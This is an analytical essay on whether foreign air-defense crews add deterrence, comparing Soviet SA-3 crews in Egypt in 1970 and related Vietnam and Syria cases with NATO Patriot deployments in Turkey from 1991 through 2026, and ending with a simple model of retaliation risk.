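The most important missile was the SA-3, which Soviet engineers had designed to hit low-flying aircraft and which had a range of about 22 miles. Before sending it to Egypt, the Soviet Union had deployed it abroad only in Eastern Europe, and only with Soviet crews. According to Ynetnews' *When Israel fought the Soviets*, the force sent to Egypt under the code name Operation Caucasus was built around the 18th Special Anti-Aircraft Rocket Division. It also included fighter regiments, radar units and electronic warfare teams. The Soviets painted their vehicles in Egyptian colors and wore uniforms resembling Egyptian ones.

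Estimates of the size of the Soviet deployment vary widely. The CIA memorandum *Soviet Impact on Egyptian-Israeli Military Balance* (May 28, 1970) counted four or five SA-3 regiments and three to five squadrons of MiG-21 fighters, which together would normally have 4,000 to 5,000 men. The missile units, with their antiaircraft guns, accounted for 2,600 to 3,700 of them, and the squadrons had between 54 and 90 pilots. An American Historical Association essay that draws on Soviet veterans' memoirs puts the whole intervention at 20,000 regular servicemen. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the CIA's covers only the units that analysts had identified by late May.

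American officials had considered in advance how disguising the Soviet crews as Egyptian might affect Moscow's response to Israeli attacks. The Wilson Center's *Washington Special Actions Group (WSAG) Meeting* (1970) reproduces the minutes of a White House crisis committee's February 9 meeting. Kissinger told the committee that if Moscow openly took responsibility for defending Cairo, it might act immediately when Israeli attacks hurt its soldiers. If it claimed that the defenses were Egyptian, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, would face less pressure at home to retaliate. Kissinger thought the Soviets would eventually feel compelled to respond either way, but that secrecy might give them a few more months.

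On this reasoning, because Moscow disguised its crews, their deaths committed it less firmly to defending Egypt than they might have otherwise. The Israeli and American governments soon learned that the crews were Soviet, but the disguise hid the deployment from the Soviet public.

### What Israel made of the Russians

Rabin told Kissinger on the morning of March 17 that Israel had spotted the first of 15 elaborate new missile sites in mid-January, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the day's conversations. The sites had concrete bunkers 300 meters long. Israel believed the sites were for SA-3s and had concentrated its air attacks on them to prevent their completion. Kissinger asked what Israel would do if Egypt finished them during a ceasefire. Rabin replied that Israel would have to accept that risk, provided Egypt stopped all shooting.

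That evening the Pentagon's intelligence agency told Israel that ten SA-3 sites were in place, with an estimated 1,500 Russians. At 10:10 p.m. Rabin called Kissinger to say that everything he had told him would now change. When Kissinger asked what Rabin had thought the sites were for, Rabin answered, "There's a difference between thinking and knowing."

The news confirmed the presence of both the missiles and the Soviet crews, so Rabin's change of mind does not show how much the crews alone mattered. His conversation with Nixon the next day is better evidence. According to Kissinger's record, Nixon said he hoped Israel would knock out the SA-3s. Rabin replied that Israel would like to, but "if we knock out the SAM sites we will face the Soviet Union alone." In Rabin's memoirs, Nixon only asked whether Israel had considered attacking, and Rabin, astonished, did not want him to say any more,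 since either a yes or a no might have limited Israel's options. In both versions Rabin was worried about the Soviet Union's reaction, which would not have been a concern if Egyptians had been operating the same missiles.

Israel bombed the SA-3 sites while they were under construction but stopped when the Russians moved in. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Yitzak Rabin and Henry Kissinger* (1970) records an April 24 meeting in which Rabin referred to an Israeli decision not to attack the Soviet-manned SA-3 positions in the Nile Valley. By then, six sites were operational around Cairo and four around Alexandria. Israel had already destroyed all the older SA-2 installations that threatened its flights near Cairo.

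This case is about as close as history comes to a test of what a patron's own crews add to deterrence. The place and the rival stayed the same, and Israel's behavior changed when the patron's soldiers arrived. But the missile also changed, from the SA-2 to the SA-3, and Rabin expected the SA-3 to bring down more Israeli aircraft, so the better missile alone might have kept Israel away. Lieutenant General John Vogt, who represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the crisis group, estimated that even a much better Egyptian defense, one as good as North Vietnam's, might bring down only one aircraft per 1,000 sorties. He also predicted that Israel would probably attack new Soviet defenses even if Soviets manned them. Losses that low would have given Israel little military reason to hold back, so it is reasonable to credit the Soviet crews with much of its restraint, though Vogt may have underrated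 the missiles.

Israeli leaders did not always admit this restraint in public. *Israel Prepares to Reply to Rogers*, a report by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA), included a claim that Soviet personnel would not deter Israel from dealing with the missiles. But Moshe Dayan, the defense minister, told an army magazine that a clash with the SA-3 crews would be "war with the Russians, no matter how it is formulated," as quoted in JTA's *Clashes Between Israeli Planes and Soviet Technicians in Egypt Spells War*. He added that Israel did not want such a war.

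Neither Dayan nor Rabin described a specific Soviet reprisal that would follow the deaths of a crew, although Dayan's remark sounds like a tripwire. They feared getting into a fight with a superpower without knowing how it would end. Schelling thought a similar uncertainty made Berlin safe. In early April, The Spectator (1970), a British magazine, called it unlikely that Soviet troops would stay and operate the missiles, because they might be killed or captured. They stayed, which gave Israel better evidence of Soviet resolve than their arrival had.

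### The end of the deep raids

By most accounts, Israel carried out its last deep raid on April 13. On April 18, eight Soviet-flown MiGs chased two Israeli planes, according to JTA's *Israel Government Announces Officially Russian Pilots Are Flying Egyptian Jets*. Rabin told Kissinger on April 24 that about 50 Soviet pilots were flying from three bases and now took off whenever Israeli planes approached.

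The CIA credited these patrols, rather than the missile crews, with deterring Israel from renewing the deep raids. Kissinger had already explained to Nixon why pilots might have a stronger effect. Ground crews could stay in defensive positions without staking Soviet prestige on a direct confrontation, but once Soviet pilots were flying against Israelis, "someone would have to lose." Rabin suspected that Israel's decision to spare the missile crews had encouraged Moscow to increase its commitment by sending the pilots.

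The raids might have ended anyway. They had not forced Nasser to accept a ceasefire on Israel's terms. On April 8 Israeli aircraft had hit a school at Bahr el-Baqar and killed more than 40 children, and Nixon had recently put off Israel's request for more planes. So it is hard to say how much the Soviets contributed to ending the raids. Their effect on Israel's decision to leave the SA-3 sites alone is clearer, because Rabin gave the reason himself.

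The protection also emboldened Egypt. Rabin said the Egyptians flew more attacks on Israeli positions in Sinai once they felt that Soviet missiles were guarding their hinterland. A patron that sends crews to calm a crisis may make it safer for the host to keep fighting.

### Why Israel kept fighting near the canal

Israel treated the canal differently. In late April, Soviet pilots were not interfering with its air attacks there, and the CIA noted in May that Israel had declared it would keep hitting targets in the area. Communist diplomats in London said that Moscow would defend Egypt's interior and its own installations there but would let the Arabs and Israelis fight over the canal, according to *Soviet Policy Appraised* (1970), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. This was an anonymous press briefing rather than a formal warning, but it matched what Soviet pilots were doing.

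In early summer the Egyptians and Soviets began moving missile defenses toward the canal. JTA's *Israelis Anxious over SAM-3 Missiles; Washington Does Not Doubt Substance of Report* reported that Israel lost three jets in a week of attacks on launching sites. Israeli officials said further losses on this scale would not stop the bombing, and General Haim Bar-Lev, the chief of staff, claimed that Israeli aircraft had destroyed five sites in recent days. The Egyptian newspaper Al-Ahram insisted that only Egyptians were manning the defenses in the combat zone and that the Israelis knew it.

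Soviet crews were fighting in Egypt by July. According to Russian accounts, an Israeli strike on July 18 killed eight men at one Soviet missile position. A week later, a Soviet fighter damaged an Israeli Skyhawk attack plane.

Several things made Israel more willing to take this risk at the canal than around Cairo. Its soldiers were dying there, and it needed control of the air to protect them and to stop Egypt from crossing. Raids near Cairo put pressure on Nasser, but Israel could give them up more easily. In the earlier model, V was larger at the canal. Israel's estimate of the chance that Moscow would retaliate, p, was probably smaller, because the Soviets had drawn their own line behind the canal and Egypt was denying that the crews were Soviet. The Soviet and Egyptian missile units were also moving forward gradually, so there was no clear moment when Israel went from fighting Egyptians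 to fighting Russians.

American support may have mattered too. In March, Rabin feared that Israel would face Moscow alone. On April 24, Kissinger told him that the United States would not tolerate Soviet use of force against Israel. The assurance was spoken and left much unspecified, but it gave Israel reason to expect that Moscow would hesitate to attack Israel itself.

### The air battle of July 30

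By the end of July Israel had decided to teach the Soviet pilots a lesson, according to Warrior Maven's *How Israel's Air Force Shot Down 5 Deadly Russian MiGs*. Israeli Russian speakers had been listening to Soviet radio traffic, so the air force had a good idea of what it faced. On July 30 it sent out aircraft as bait while its best pilots waited for the Soviets. The Israelis shot down five MiGs, killing four Soviet pilots, and lost no planes.

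An unnamed American diplomat had warned in the spring that an Israeli victory over Soviet pilots might lead to all-out war or a confrontation with the United States, according to JTA's *Nixon Orders Full Study of Reports Dealing with Presence of Russian Pilots*. Neither happened, and Moscow did not bomb Israel or openly enter the war.

Secrecy made this restraint easier. In a memoir described in the American Historical Association essay, a Soviet political officer recalled burning copies of Pravda so that his troops would not read its front-page denial that they were in combat along the canal. Slack's theory requires citizens to demand revenge, but Soviet citizens could hardly do so for a battle their government denied. Israel also did not publicly identify the dead pilots as Soviet at the time.

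Moscow also had a ceasefire within reach. Nasser had accepted an American proposal a week before the battle. On July 27 Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, sent Nixon a message about the Soviet "military presence" in Egypt. Kissinger (1970) forwarded the message with a note that called it forthcoming. Kosygin refused to promise a withdrawal in advance, but suggested that outside powers could discuss their presence in the region after a political settlement. A Soviet attack on Israel three days later would have ruined that overture. It would also have risked a clash with the United States, and the American estimate of March 5 had concluded that Moscow did not consider its position in the Middle East worth a serious risk of nuclear war.

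These explanations could all be true, and none depends on knowing what the Soviet leaders said to each other after the battle. The defeat may also have made them keener on a ceasefire. In any case, Israel had killed Soviet airmen in a deliberate ambush and suffered no reprisal on its own territory.

Earlier Soviet deaths had led to more protection for Egypt rather than retaliation. At the crisis group's meeting on February 11, a CIA official reported that Nasser had spoken of Soviet irritation over an Israeli air attack that had killed one Soviet and wounded others, including a general. If the irritation influenced Moscow, it encouraged the Soviets to strengthen Egypt's defenses. A rival that expects this response has a reason to avoid killing the patron's soldiers, because it may later face better defenses, but this is a much smaller threat than war.

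### Missiles behind a ceasefire

The ceasefire took effect late on August 7 and barred both sides from strengthening their positions near the canal. That same night, Egypt began moving SA-2s and SA-3s into the truce zone with Soviet help, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The War of Attrition* (1970). In late October, Israel's intelligence chief, Aharon Yariv, estimated that there were 40 to 50 operational batteries there, about a third of them SA-3s with Soviet crews, and about 3,000 Russians (JTA, *Gen. Yariv Charges 40-50 Missiles in Truce Zone, 3000 Soviet Troops, Technicians*, 1970). Moscow said it had no personnel near the canal, and Israeli politicians mocked the claim (JTA, *Soviet Contention That It Has No Personnel in Canal Area Ridiculed*, 1970).

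Israel complained to the United Nations but did not bomb the batteries. The Soviet crews were probably not the main reason, since Israel had attacked sites in the same area in July despite the Russians there. By August a ceasefire was in effect, and bombing would have meant restarting the war and angering the United States, on which Israel relied for aircraft. The crews may have added to Israel's caution, but with the ceasefire in place they no longer needed to deter an attack by themselves.

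### North Vietnam, 1965

American leaders had faced a similar decision five years earlier. In April 1965 reconnaissance aircraft photographed the first SA-2 site under construction near Hanoi. American commanders wanted to bomb the sites before the missiles were ready. President Johnson's civilian advisers held them back, partly because a raid might kill Soviet technicians and draw Moscow further into the war. Some also doubted that the missiles were meant to be used. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, later recalled that John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, had dismissed the missiles as a Russian political gesture to appease Hanoi.

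On July 24 a Soviet crew shot down an American Phantom. Johnson and his advisers again discussed the risk of killing Russians, and this time he approved an attack, though only on two sites outside the immediate area of Hanoi. The United States struck on July 27 and lost six planes to gunfire and a collision. One site turned out to hold a dummy, and the other was empty. The United States kept attacking missile sites for years but continued to restrict its bombing around Hanoi and Haiphong. By official Russian figures, fewer than 20 Soviet servicemen died in Vietnam during the war, and Moscow never attacked American forces in response.

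In North Vietnam, Soviet crews helped delay an attack on the missile sites by more than three months, which gave the North time to make them operational. After the crews killed an American, the sites around them became targets. The crews had a weaker effect there than in Egypt, where Israel spared the completed sites in the interior. The United States was a nuclear superpower and did not have to fear facing the Soviet Union alone. It was also losing aircraft to these missiles over a country it was already bombing. Israel could protect its planes from the SA-3s around Cairo by giving up the deep raids.

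American officials remembered the Vietnam War mainly for the aircraft they lost. In a February 1970 memorandum, Kissinger wrote that the Soviets might give Egypt a dense belt of missiles and guns like North Vietnam's, with Soviet personnel in less exposed positions. Nixon wrote in the margin, "It worked in Vietnam against us!" The passage was about the attacker's aircraft losses, so Nixon was crediting the defenses rather than any danger of Soviet retaliation.

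### Syria and the handover of batteries

Within a few hours in June 1982, Israel destroyed most of the missile batteries that Syrian crews were operating in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Over the following winter the Soviet Union sent Syria the SA-5, a missile with a range of roughly 150 miles, this time with Soviet crews. They manned two sites well inside Syria, from which they could have fired at aircraft over Lebanon and parts of Israel.

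Israel did not attack the Soviet-crewed SA-5 sites. But the crews did not fire at Israeli aircraft, and Israel had far less reason to attack these distant launchers than the batteries that had threatened it in the Bekaa. The sites also didn't extend Soviet protection to Syria's forces in Lebanon in practice. When American aircraft bombed Syrian positions there in December 1983, the Syrians shot down two of the planes with shorter-range weapons, and the SA-5s were not fired. The Soviet crews probably made an Israeli strike on the SA-5 sites less attractive, but there is little sign that Israel was considering one.

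By about 1985 the Soviets had trained Syrian crews and handed the missiles over to them. Israel still did not attack the sites, though it should have been more tempted to once the Soviet crews left if those crews had been the sites' main protection. This is modest evidence that the Soviet crews had added little protection by then. A more determined rival might have attacked.

The Soviets had earlier handed over batteries in North Vietnam, where their crews fired the first SA-2s while Vietnamese trainees watched, then changed places with them and stayed on as advisers. In Egypt the change was more political. Anwar Sadat, who had succeeded Nasser, expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers in July 1972. Borshchevskaya (2018), in *Book Review*, discusses a revisionist history by Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez that challenges both the usual view that the expulsion was a major defeat for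 Moscow and the belief that détente restrained the Soviet Union in Egypt.

In 1970, Egypt needed Soviet crews because it could not run a missile defense of this kind by itself. The crews' lasting contribution near the canal was to give Egypt the time and training to learn. When Egypt crossed the canal in October 1973, Egyptians were operating the missile belt that the Soviets had helped move forward in 1970, and they shot down many Israeli aircraft in the first days of the war.

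## NATO batteries in Turkey, 1991 to 2026

The Soviet Union had no defense treaty with Egypt in 1970, so Israel had to judge Moscow's commitment mostly by what Soviet forces did. Turkey's allies, by contrast, had promised to help defend it when it joined NATO in 1952, decades before any of them sent a Patriot crew. They sent crews to defend against Iraqi missiles in 1991 and 2003, Syrian missiles from 2013, and Iranian missiles in 2026. Rivals who saw those crews already knew about the treaty, so how much the crews could add as a signal of commitment depends on how firm the treaty is.

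### What Article 5 promises

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on them all. Each ally must then assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force." The drafters chose this loose wording in 1949 largely because the US Senate would not accept a treaty that could take the country to war without Congress. An ally can meet the obligation by bombing the attacker, or by sending ammunition or a field hospital. The allies have invoked the article only once, after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and one of their first joint responses was to send surveillance aircraft to patrol American airspace.

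Article 6 also covers attacks on any member's forces in Turkey, so a missile that killed Spanish soldiers at a Turkish base would be an attack on Spain as well as on Turkey. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that states may use force in collective self-defense only if the victim state asks for help. If a missile killed only Turks, Turkey could therefore prevent a collective response by not asking, but Spanish deaths would give Spain its own claim to collective defense. The treaty would still let Spain decide how to respond.

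### Crews against Iraq

During the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot crews guarded Incirlik, the air base near Adana in southern Turkey from which American aircraft bombed Iraq. Dutch crews guarded Diyarbakır, farther east. Germany sent aircraft and shorter-range air defenses, but politicians in Bonn argued about whether Germany would have to fight if Iraq attacked Turkey in response to the American raids.

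Iraq fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in the 1991 Gulf War but none at Turkey. The presence of foreign Patriot crews in Turkey can't alone explain why Iraq didn't attack it, because Saudi Arabia had American Patriot crews too.

In February 2003, with an American invasion of Iraq approaching, France, Germany and Belgium blocked NATO from planning Turkey's defense, on the grounds that planning would treat the war as inevitable. Turkey then called for consultations under Article 4, which any member can do when it feels threatened. The other allies bypassed France by moving the decision to a committee on which France did not sit, and the Netherlands sent three Patriot batteries to southeastern Turkey. Germany supplied interceptors for the Dutch batteries but no Patriot crews. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory. Iraq again fired nothing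 at Turkey, and the Dutch went home that spring.

The allies were all bound by the same treaty, but their quarrel over even planning for Turkey's defense gave Baghdad good reason to doubt that all of them would respond to an attack on Turkey. With Dutch crews there, Baghdad could at least identify one government that would have had to account for the deaths of its own soldiers if an attack killed them.

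### Six batteries against Syria

After Syrian shells killed several people in Turkey in 2012, Ankara asked NATO for air defenses, and NATO's foreign ministers agreed on December 4. The United States put two Patriot batteries at Gaziantep, Germany put two at Kahramanmaraş, and the Netherlands put two at Adana. The first battery became operational on January 26, 2013, according to NATO's *PATRIOT Deployment* (2015). Donna Miles reported in *U.S., NATO Patriots Deploy to Augment Turkish Air Defenses* (2013) that about 400 Americans came to operate the two American batteries. By May 2015, Spain had replaced the two Dutch batteries with one of its own, and the five batteries in Turkey had about 750 troops, roughly 150 of them with the Spanish battery.

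The batteries could protect only a small part of Turkey. If NATO's figure of 15 to 20 kilometers is the radius of the area that one battery defends against ballistic missiles, six batteries could cover at most about 7,500 square kilometers, or 1 percent of the country. The allies put them near cities, where they could protect more people. An American colonel said his first battery would help protect more than 1.5 million people in and around Gaziantep, and Nextgov's *First U.S. patriot battery goes live in Turkey* gives a figure of roughly 3.5 million for the whole operation, nearly 5 percent of the population.

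The Patriots were there in case Syria used ballistic missiles, possibly with chemical warheads. Syria had many such missiles and was firing them at rebels; NATO detected several hundred launches inside Syria between 2012 and the spring of 2015. But the request for Patriots followed deaths in Turkey from artillery shells, which Patriots could not stop. This suggests that the allies wanted to show support as well as to intercept missiles.

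A NATO spokesman explained the first American battery by saying, "This is what NATO allies do for each other," and a Turkish officer called it a sign of solidarity. When the United States extended the deployment for another year in November 2013, a Pentagon spokesman described it as defensive and a concrete demonstration of solidarity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. These statements were addressed to the Turkish government at least as much as to the Syrian government.

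Vice Admiral Charles Martoglio, the deputy commander of American forces in Europe, said the deployment would not support a no-fly zone or any offensive operation. NATO's ministers said it would help calm the crisis on the border. These assurances were meant partly for the German parliament, which had to approve the mission, and partly for Russian leaders, who had seen a no-fly zone over Libya in 2011 grow into an air campaign that helped bring down the government there.

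Syria, Russia and Iran objected to the deployment. The Syrian foreign ministry called Turkey's request a provocation. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, warned that the more weapons there were near the border, the greater the risk that someone would use them. Iran's top general, Hassan Firouzabadi, said the batteries could help start a world war. These objections don't show that the three governments expected NATO to avenge an attack on a crew. Lavrov was warning about escalation in general, and all three governments had reason to make the deployment look aggressive, whatever they privately thought of it.

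In *Turkey, Syria, and the NATO Umbrella* (2012), Marc Pierini, a former European Union ambassador to Turkey, wrote that the deployment drew a red line for Damascus around Turkish territory. He thought it also sent a signal to Syria's backers, whom Western governments expected to restrain Syria. He stressed how limited the Western commitment was, since the batteries accompanied a policy of sending neither troops nor aircraft into Syria.

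The limits on the batteries' use made it easier for Syria to avoid a fight with NATO. Syrian commanders could do so by not firing at Turkey, and the batteries did not threaten their operations inside Syria. But the allies explained in detail what the crews would not do, and said almost nothing about what would happen if Syria killed some of them. By deploying the batteries, NATO promised to try to intercept missiles, but any further response still depended on Article 5.

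The limits also restrained Turkey. NATO's supreme commander had operational command of the batteries and delegated it to the alliance's air headquarters at Ramstein in Germany. Pierini pointed out that Turkey would therefore have to operate within the alliance's chain of command and rules of engagement. Egypt had used its Soviet protection to step up attacks on Israeli positions in 1970, but Turkey could not count on the NATO batteries for cover if it went into Syria on its own.

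As far as is publicly known, the batteries never fired. Syria may not have needed deterring, since it had little to gain from a war with Turkey while it was losing ground to rebels. If it did, the batteries' record doesn't show whether the interceptors, the crews or the treaty deterred a missile attack.

### The withdrawals of 2015

In August 2015, Germany and the United States announced within a couple of days of each other that they were withdrawing their batteries. Germany said the threat now came mainly from the Islamic State. The United States said its batteries needed modernizing and could return within a week if Turkey needed them.

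Russia began bombing in Syria at the end of September 2015, and in early October its aircraft crossed into Turkish airspace. Ankara wanted the Patriots to stay, but the American batteries left that month and the German ones followed. In November, Turkish fighters shot down a Russian bomber near the border, and NATO put together a package of air patrols and other support for Turkey.

Turkish leaders took the withdrawal as evidence that their allies' protection was unreliable, and some commentators suspected it was punishment for Turkey's new bombing campaign against Kurdish militants. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government later used the episode to justify buying S-400 air defense systems from Russia. The first arrived in 2019, and the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter program.

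Article 5 had not changed in the autumn of 2015, so Ankara was disappointed at losing something the treaty did not supply. It may have valued the soldiers' presence as a pledge, but losing the interceptors, and the embarrassment of having to ask for them, probably bothered it more. As a replacement, it chose a Russian system that Turks would operate, which provides interceptors and independence but does not commit any other country to Turkey's defense.

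A rival could see that the allies had renewed the mission only a year at a time, and that the United States and Germany stopped just as Russia, a nuclear power, began to fly along the border. Quek finds this weakness in installment costs, which the sender can stop incurring. The United States offered to send its batteries back within a week if needed, but their crews couldn't serve as a tripwire in Gaziantep while stationed in Texas or Germany.

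The Spanish battery has stayed at Incirlik, where its troops have served in six-month rotations since January 2015, according to Libertad Digital's *Cazas F16 turcos ponen a prueba a una batería antiaérea Patriot española* (2026). That makes more than twenty contingents by the autumn of 2026. Italy also kept an air defense battery in Turkey from 2016 to 2019. Spain has shown persistence, which is expensive over a decade, but few people in Damascus or Tehran are likely to have feared Spanish retaliation.

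### Four missiles in March 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran, which responded with missile and drone attacks across the region. Turkey had tried to mediate before the war and wanted to stay out of it. Within five weeks, NATO forces intercepted four ballistic missiles that the alliance said had come from Iran. None caused reported casualties in Turkey.

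| Date | Where | What followed within days |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Interceptor debris fell in Dörtyol, in Hatay province | Turkey protested to Iran; NATO raised its missile defense readiness |
| March 9 | Over Gaziantep | The United States closed its consulate in Adana and sent a Patriot battery to Malatya province |
| March 13 | Near Incirlik | Turkey asked Iran for an explanation; NATO sent another Patriot battery to Incirlik |
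| March 30 | In Turkish airspace | NATO repeated that it would defend all its members |

American destroyers in the eastern Mediterranean shot down the first three Iranian missiles with SM-3 interceptors, according to a defense official quoted in a Business Insider report that Def-Geopolitics (2026) reposted. The Turkish defense ministry credited the fourth interception to NATO forces in the eastern Mediterranean. Spain's defense minister, Margarita Robles, said the Spanish crew at Incirlik had shared information that made the first interception possible, as reported in The Olive Press' *Spanish forces in Turkey supplied critical data to the US frigate* (2026). No crew on Turkish soil is clearly known to have fired, although Rudaw's *NATO intercepts fourth Iranian ‘ballistic’ missile in Turkish airspace* (2026) credits the Spanish battery with a share in the first interception.

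Nobody outside Iran knows for certain what the missiles were supposed to hit. A Turkish official told AFP that the first was meant for a base in Cyprus and had veered off course (AFP, carried by Al-Monitor, 2026). Cyprus Mail's *Turkey intercepts ballistic missile in eastern Mediterranean* (2026) reports that intelligence and diplomatic sources in both Turkey and Cyprus said the target was Incirlik. The official had a reason to prefer the Cyprus account, because a stray missile does not require Turkey to respond. Reports also said the third missile was headed for the area around Incirlik, which is harder to explain by the same accident.

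Iran's general staff said on March 5 that it had fired no missiles at "friendly" Turkey, as Andrew Gray reported in *Exclusive-NATO's Rutte does not see need to invoke Art. 5* (2026). After the second missile, President Masoud Pezeshkian told Erdoğan that it had not come from Iran. According to Nazli (2026), in *US deploys Patriot air defence system at Nato base in Turkey*, Iranian officials suggested that someone had staged the launches to make Iran look guilty, and offered a joint investigation. Hakan Fidan, the Turkish foreign minister, replied that the denials contradicted Turkey's radar data, which traced the missiles to launch sites in Iran.

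#### Where the new batteries went

The battery that arrived in Malatya around March 10 was sent to protect the long-range American radar at Kürecik, which has supplied data to NATO's missile defenses since 2012. NATO had used the radar to identify the first two missiles. After the third, Allied Air Command at Ramstein authorized another Patriot battery for Incirlik, next to the Spanish one, bringing the total in Turkey to three (Yaylali 2026, *NATO sends Patriot system to protect key air-defense radar in Turkey*, and Yaylali's later report on Incirlik).

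The allies put their batteries around Turkish cities in 2013, but in 2026 they put the new ones beside a radar that helps defend much of Europe and an air base that American forces use. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, told Reuters (2026) that the Spanish Patriots in Turkey were "defending key American interests." Allies would want to protect such sites even if they had no intention of fighting for Turkey, so Iran could learn little about their intentions from where they placed the batteries.

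Washington also told American citizens to leave southeastern Turkey after the second missile, according to Al-Monitor, while it was sending in a missile crew. The warning was an ordinary precaution, but it also fits Reiter's view that leaders try to limit the deaths that might push them into a war.

#### Keeping Article 5 out of it

After the first missile, officials accused Iran of aiming at an ally but declined to treat the launch as an attack covered by Article 5. NATO's spokesperson condemned "Iran's targeting of Türkiye" (Hacaoglu and Kozok, 2026, *NATO shoots down Iranian ballistic missile headed for Turkey*). The same day, Pete Hegseth, the American defense secretary, played down the idea that one missile might trigger Article 5. The next day Rutte said, "Nobody's talking about Article 5."

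Turkey never asked for collective defense in 2026, and its senior officials did not even mention the consultations that Article 4 provides for, as Tuvan Gumrukcu reported in *Turkey says NATO defences destroyed incoming Iran missile* (2026). In 2003, Turkey had requested those consultations before any Iraqi attack. This time it reserved the right to respond and later warned that its tolerance had limits, but Erdoğan said that his main goal was to keep Turkey out of the "blaze."

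Ankara wanted reinforcement without automatic escalation, as the trade publication Army Recognition notes in *NATO Patriot Air Defense Deployed in Türkiye’s Malatya*. NATO's standing air defense plan made this easy because it lets the alliance's air commander raise readiness and position the systems that members provide. Turkey could get more crews without a vote declaring it under attack. But because the crews could arrive without any collective decision about retaliation, their arrival was poor evidence that the allies had made one.

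The same analysis describes the Malatya battery as a signal to Tehran that gave it more to lose from further missile activity near Turkey. The battery certainly made a missile aimed at Malatya more likely to fail. According to Al-Monitor, Turkish officials also warned that their country had the force to take "punitive" measures. That was a threat of Turkish rather than NATO action, and NATO officials kept saying that Article 5 would not come into play.

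#### From the ceasefire to December

A ceasefire began in April. Rutte visited Ankara on April 22 and promised that NATO would always do "what is necessary" to defend Turkey (News, *NATO will always defend Türkiye*, 2026). On June 16 the Turkish defense ministry announced that Italy would send a SAMP/T, a Franco-Italian system that can stop aircraft and some ballistic missiles, to an air base at Konya in central Turkey (Hürriyet Daily News, *Italy to deploy air defense system in central Türkiye*, 2026). On June 24 about 150 German soldiers took over at Kürecik from the Americans, whose 90-day assignment had ended.

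Germany had planned to stay until September but extended the mission to April 2027, making it eleven months long instead of four, according to Linnemann (2026) in *Bundeswehr*. The extension was sensible because the war had not really ended. In mid-November Iran and American forces were exchanging attacks again, and American intelligence estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles left, though officials considered the estimate uncertain. Erdoğan was urging President Trump not to resume the bombing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran warns it will not wait for another US attack*. On December 3 Turkey's defense ministry confirmed that the Germans were still on duty, according to Malatya Haber's *MSB Açıkladı* (2026).

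### Did the crews add anything to the treaty?

One view is that the batteries added very little to deterrence. The allies had already promised to treat an attack on Turkey as an attack on themselves, and American troops had been at Incirlik for decades, so a rival considering a strike there already had to weigh the risk of killing Americans. A few dozen more people in a control station and its support vehicles would hardly change the rival's decision.

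The other view starts from Article 5, which lets each ally decide for itself what response is necessary. A rival may therefore think it can hit Turkey and face only a few sanctions and a statement. A government whose own soldiers have just died will find it harder to limit itself to that response. The crews would then serve the same purpose as the troops in Schelling's account of Berlin, because their deaths would force their own government to decide how to respond.

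The 2003 dispute and the German debate of 1991 both support the second view, or at least its premise. Allies do read the treaty differently when they dislike the war that led to the attack. Germany's decision in 2003 to send interceptors without crews suggests that its government saw a difference between sending interceptors and sending troops to operate them.

The handover at Kürecik in June 2026, when Germans replaced Americans, suggests that a crew's nationality does not matter a great deal. The United States can do far more damage to Iran than Germany can, yet Turkey and NATO treated the change as a routine rotation. DonanımHaber's *MSB açıkladı* (2026) explains that the number of systems in Turkey would not increase, because the American one was moving elsewhere. It lists the remaining systems by type of missile, which fits a host state concerned with its supply of interceptors. Tehran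 may have seen the change differently, but nobody has published what it thought.

Iran's choice of targets suggests that the NATO treaty deterred it more than foreign crews did. Rudaw reports that Iran launched thousands of drones and missiles across the Middle East, many of them at Gulf states. None of those states belonged to NATO, but some had American Patriot crews. Four missiles came toward Turkey, a NATO member that began the war with one Spanish battery. If Iran had mainly feared hitting foreign crews, one would expect it to have fired more at Turkey than at the Gulf states with American crews.

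Even this doesn't prove that Article 5 deterred Iran, which had other reasons for restraint that might have been enough if Turkey had never joined NATO. Turkey had tried to prevent the war, and both Ankara and Washington denied that Incirlik had any part in the bombing. Iran claimed to be striking American assets in the Gulf. Iran also shares a long border with Turkey and needed at least one neighbor that would still carry messages for it.

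The record therefore supports only a fairly narrow version of the second view, which is that a crew gives its own government a legal and political stake that the treaty alone does not. No rival has ever killed a member of one of these crews in an attack, so it is unknown how that government would respond.

### Why NATO did not retaliate

When missiles came toward Turkey in March 2026, NATO responded with condemnation and more air defenses. This does not necessarily mean that the alliance's promise was empty, since the Soviet Union reacted in much the same way when Israel first killed its men in Egypt.

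But an intercepted missile is a very mild test of NATO's commitment. Nobody died, the targets were in doubt, Iran denied responsibility, and Turkey did not ask for help. The United States was also already bombing Iran. By late March its Middle East command had reported striking more than 11,000 targets, so it is hard to see what an additional American reprisal on Turkey's behalf would have looked like. The episode shows that NATO will tolerate at least a few missiles if it shoots them down, but we can infer little from it about what the allies would do if one hit a barracks.

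That tolerance does have a consequence for the earlier model, in which a rival attacks if (1 − d)V > pC. The model assumed that the chance of retaliation, p, was the same whether or not the interceptors worked. Suppose instead that the allies retaliate only when a missile gets through, and then only with some probability r. For a single missile that the defenses stop with probability d, p becomes (1 − d)r, and the rival attacks if

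(1 − d)V > (1 − d)rC,

which simplifies to V > rC. The interceptors have dropped out. With V at 100 and C at 300, r has to reach one in three to deter the shot, just as p did when there was no battery at all. Good defenses halve or quarter what the rival can expect to gain, but they reduce its risk of punishment by the same proportion. They may still persuade it that a shot isn't worth the price of the missile. They no longer make up for a doubtful threat.

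A large salvo is riskier for the rival than a single missile. If each missile has a 10 percent chance of getting through and doing the kind of harm that might bring retaliation, the chance that at least one of twenty will do so is about 88 percent. A rival that expects this policy should therefore avoid barrages and feel freer to fire missiles one at a time, a few days apart, and deny firing them. Turkey saw this pattern in March, though it would have looked the same if the missiles really were strays or errors.

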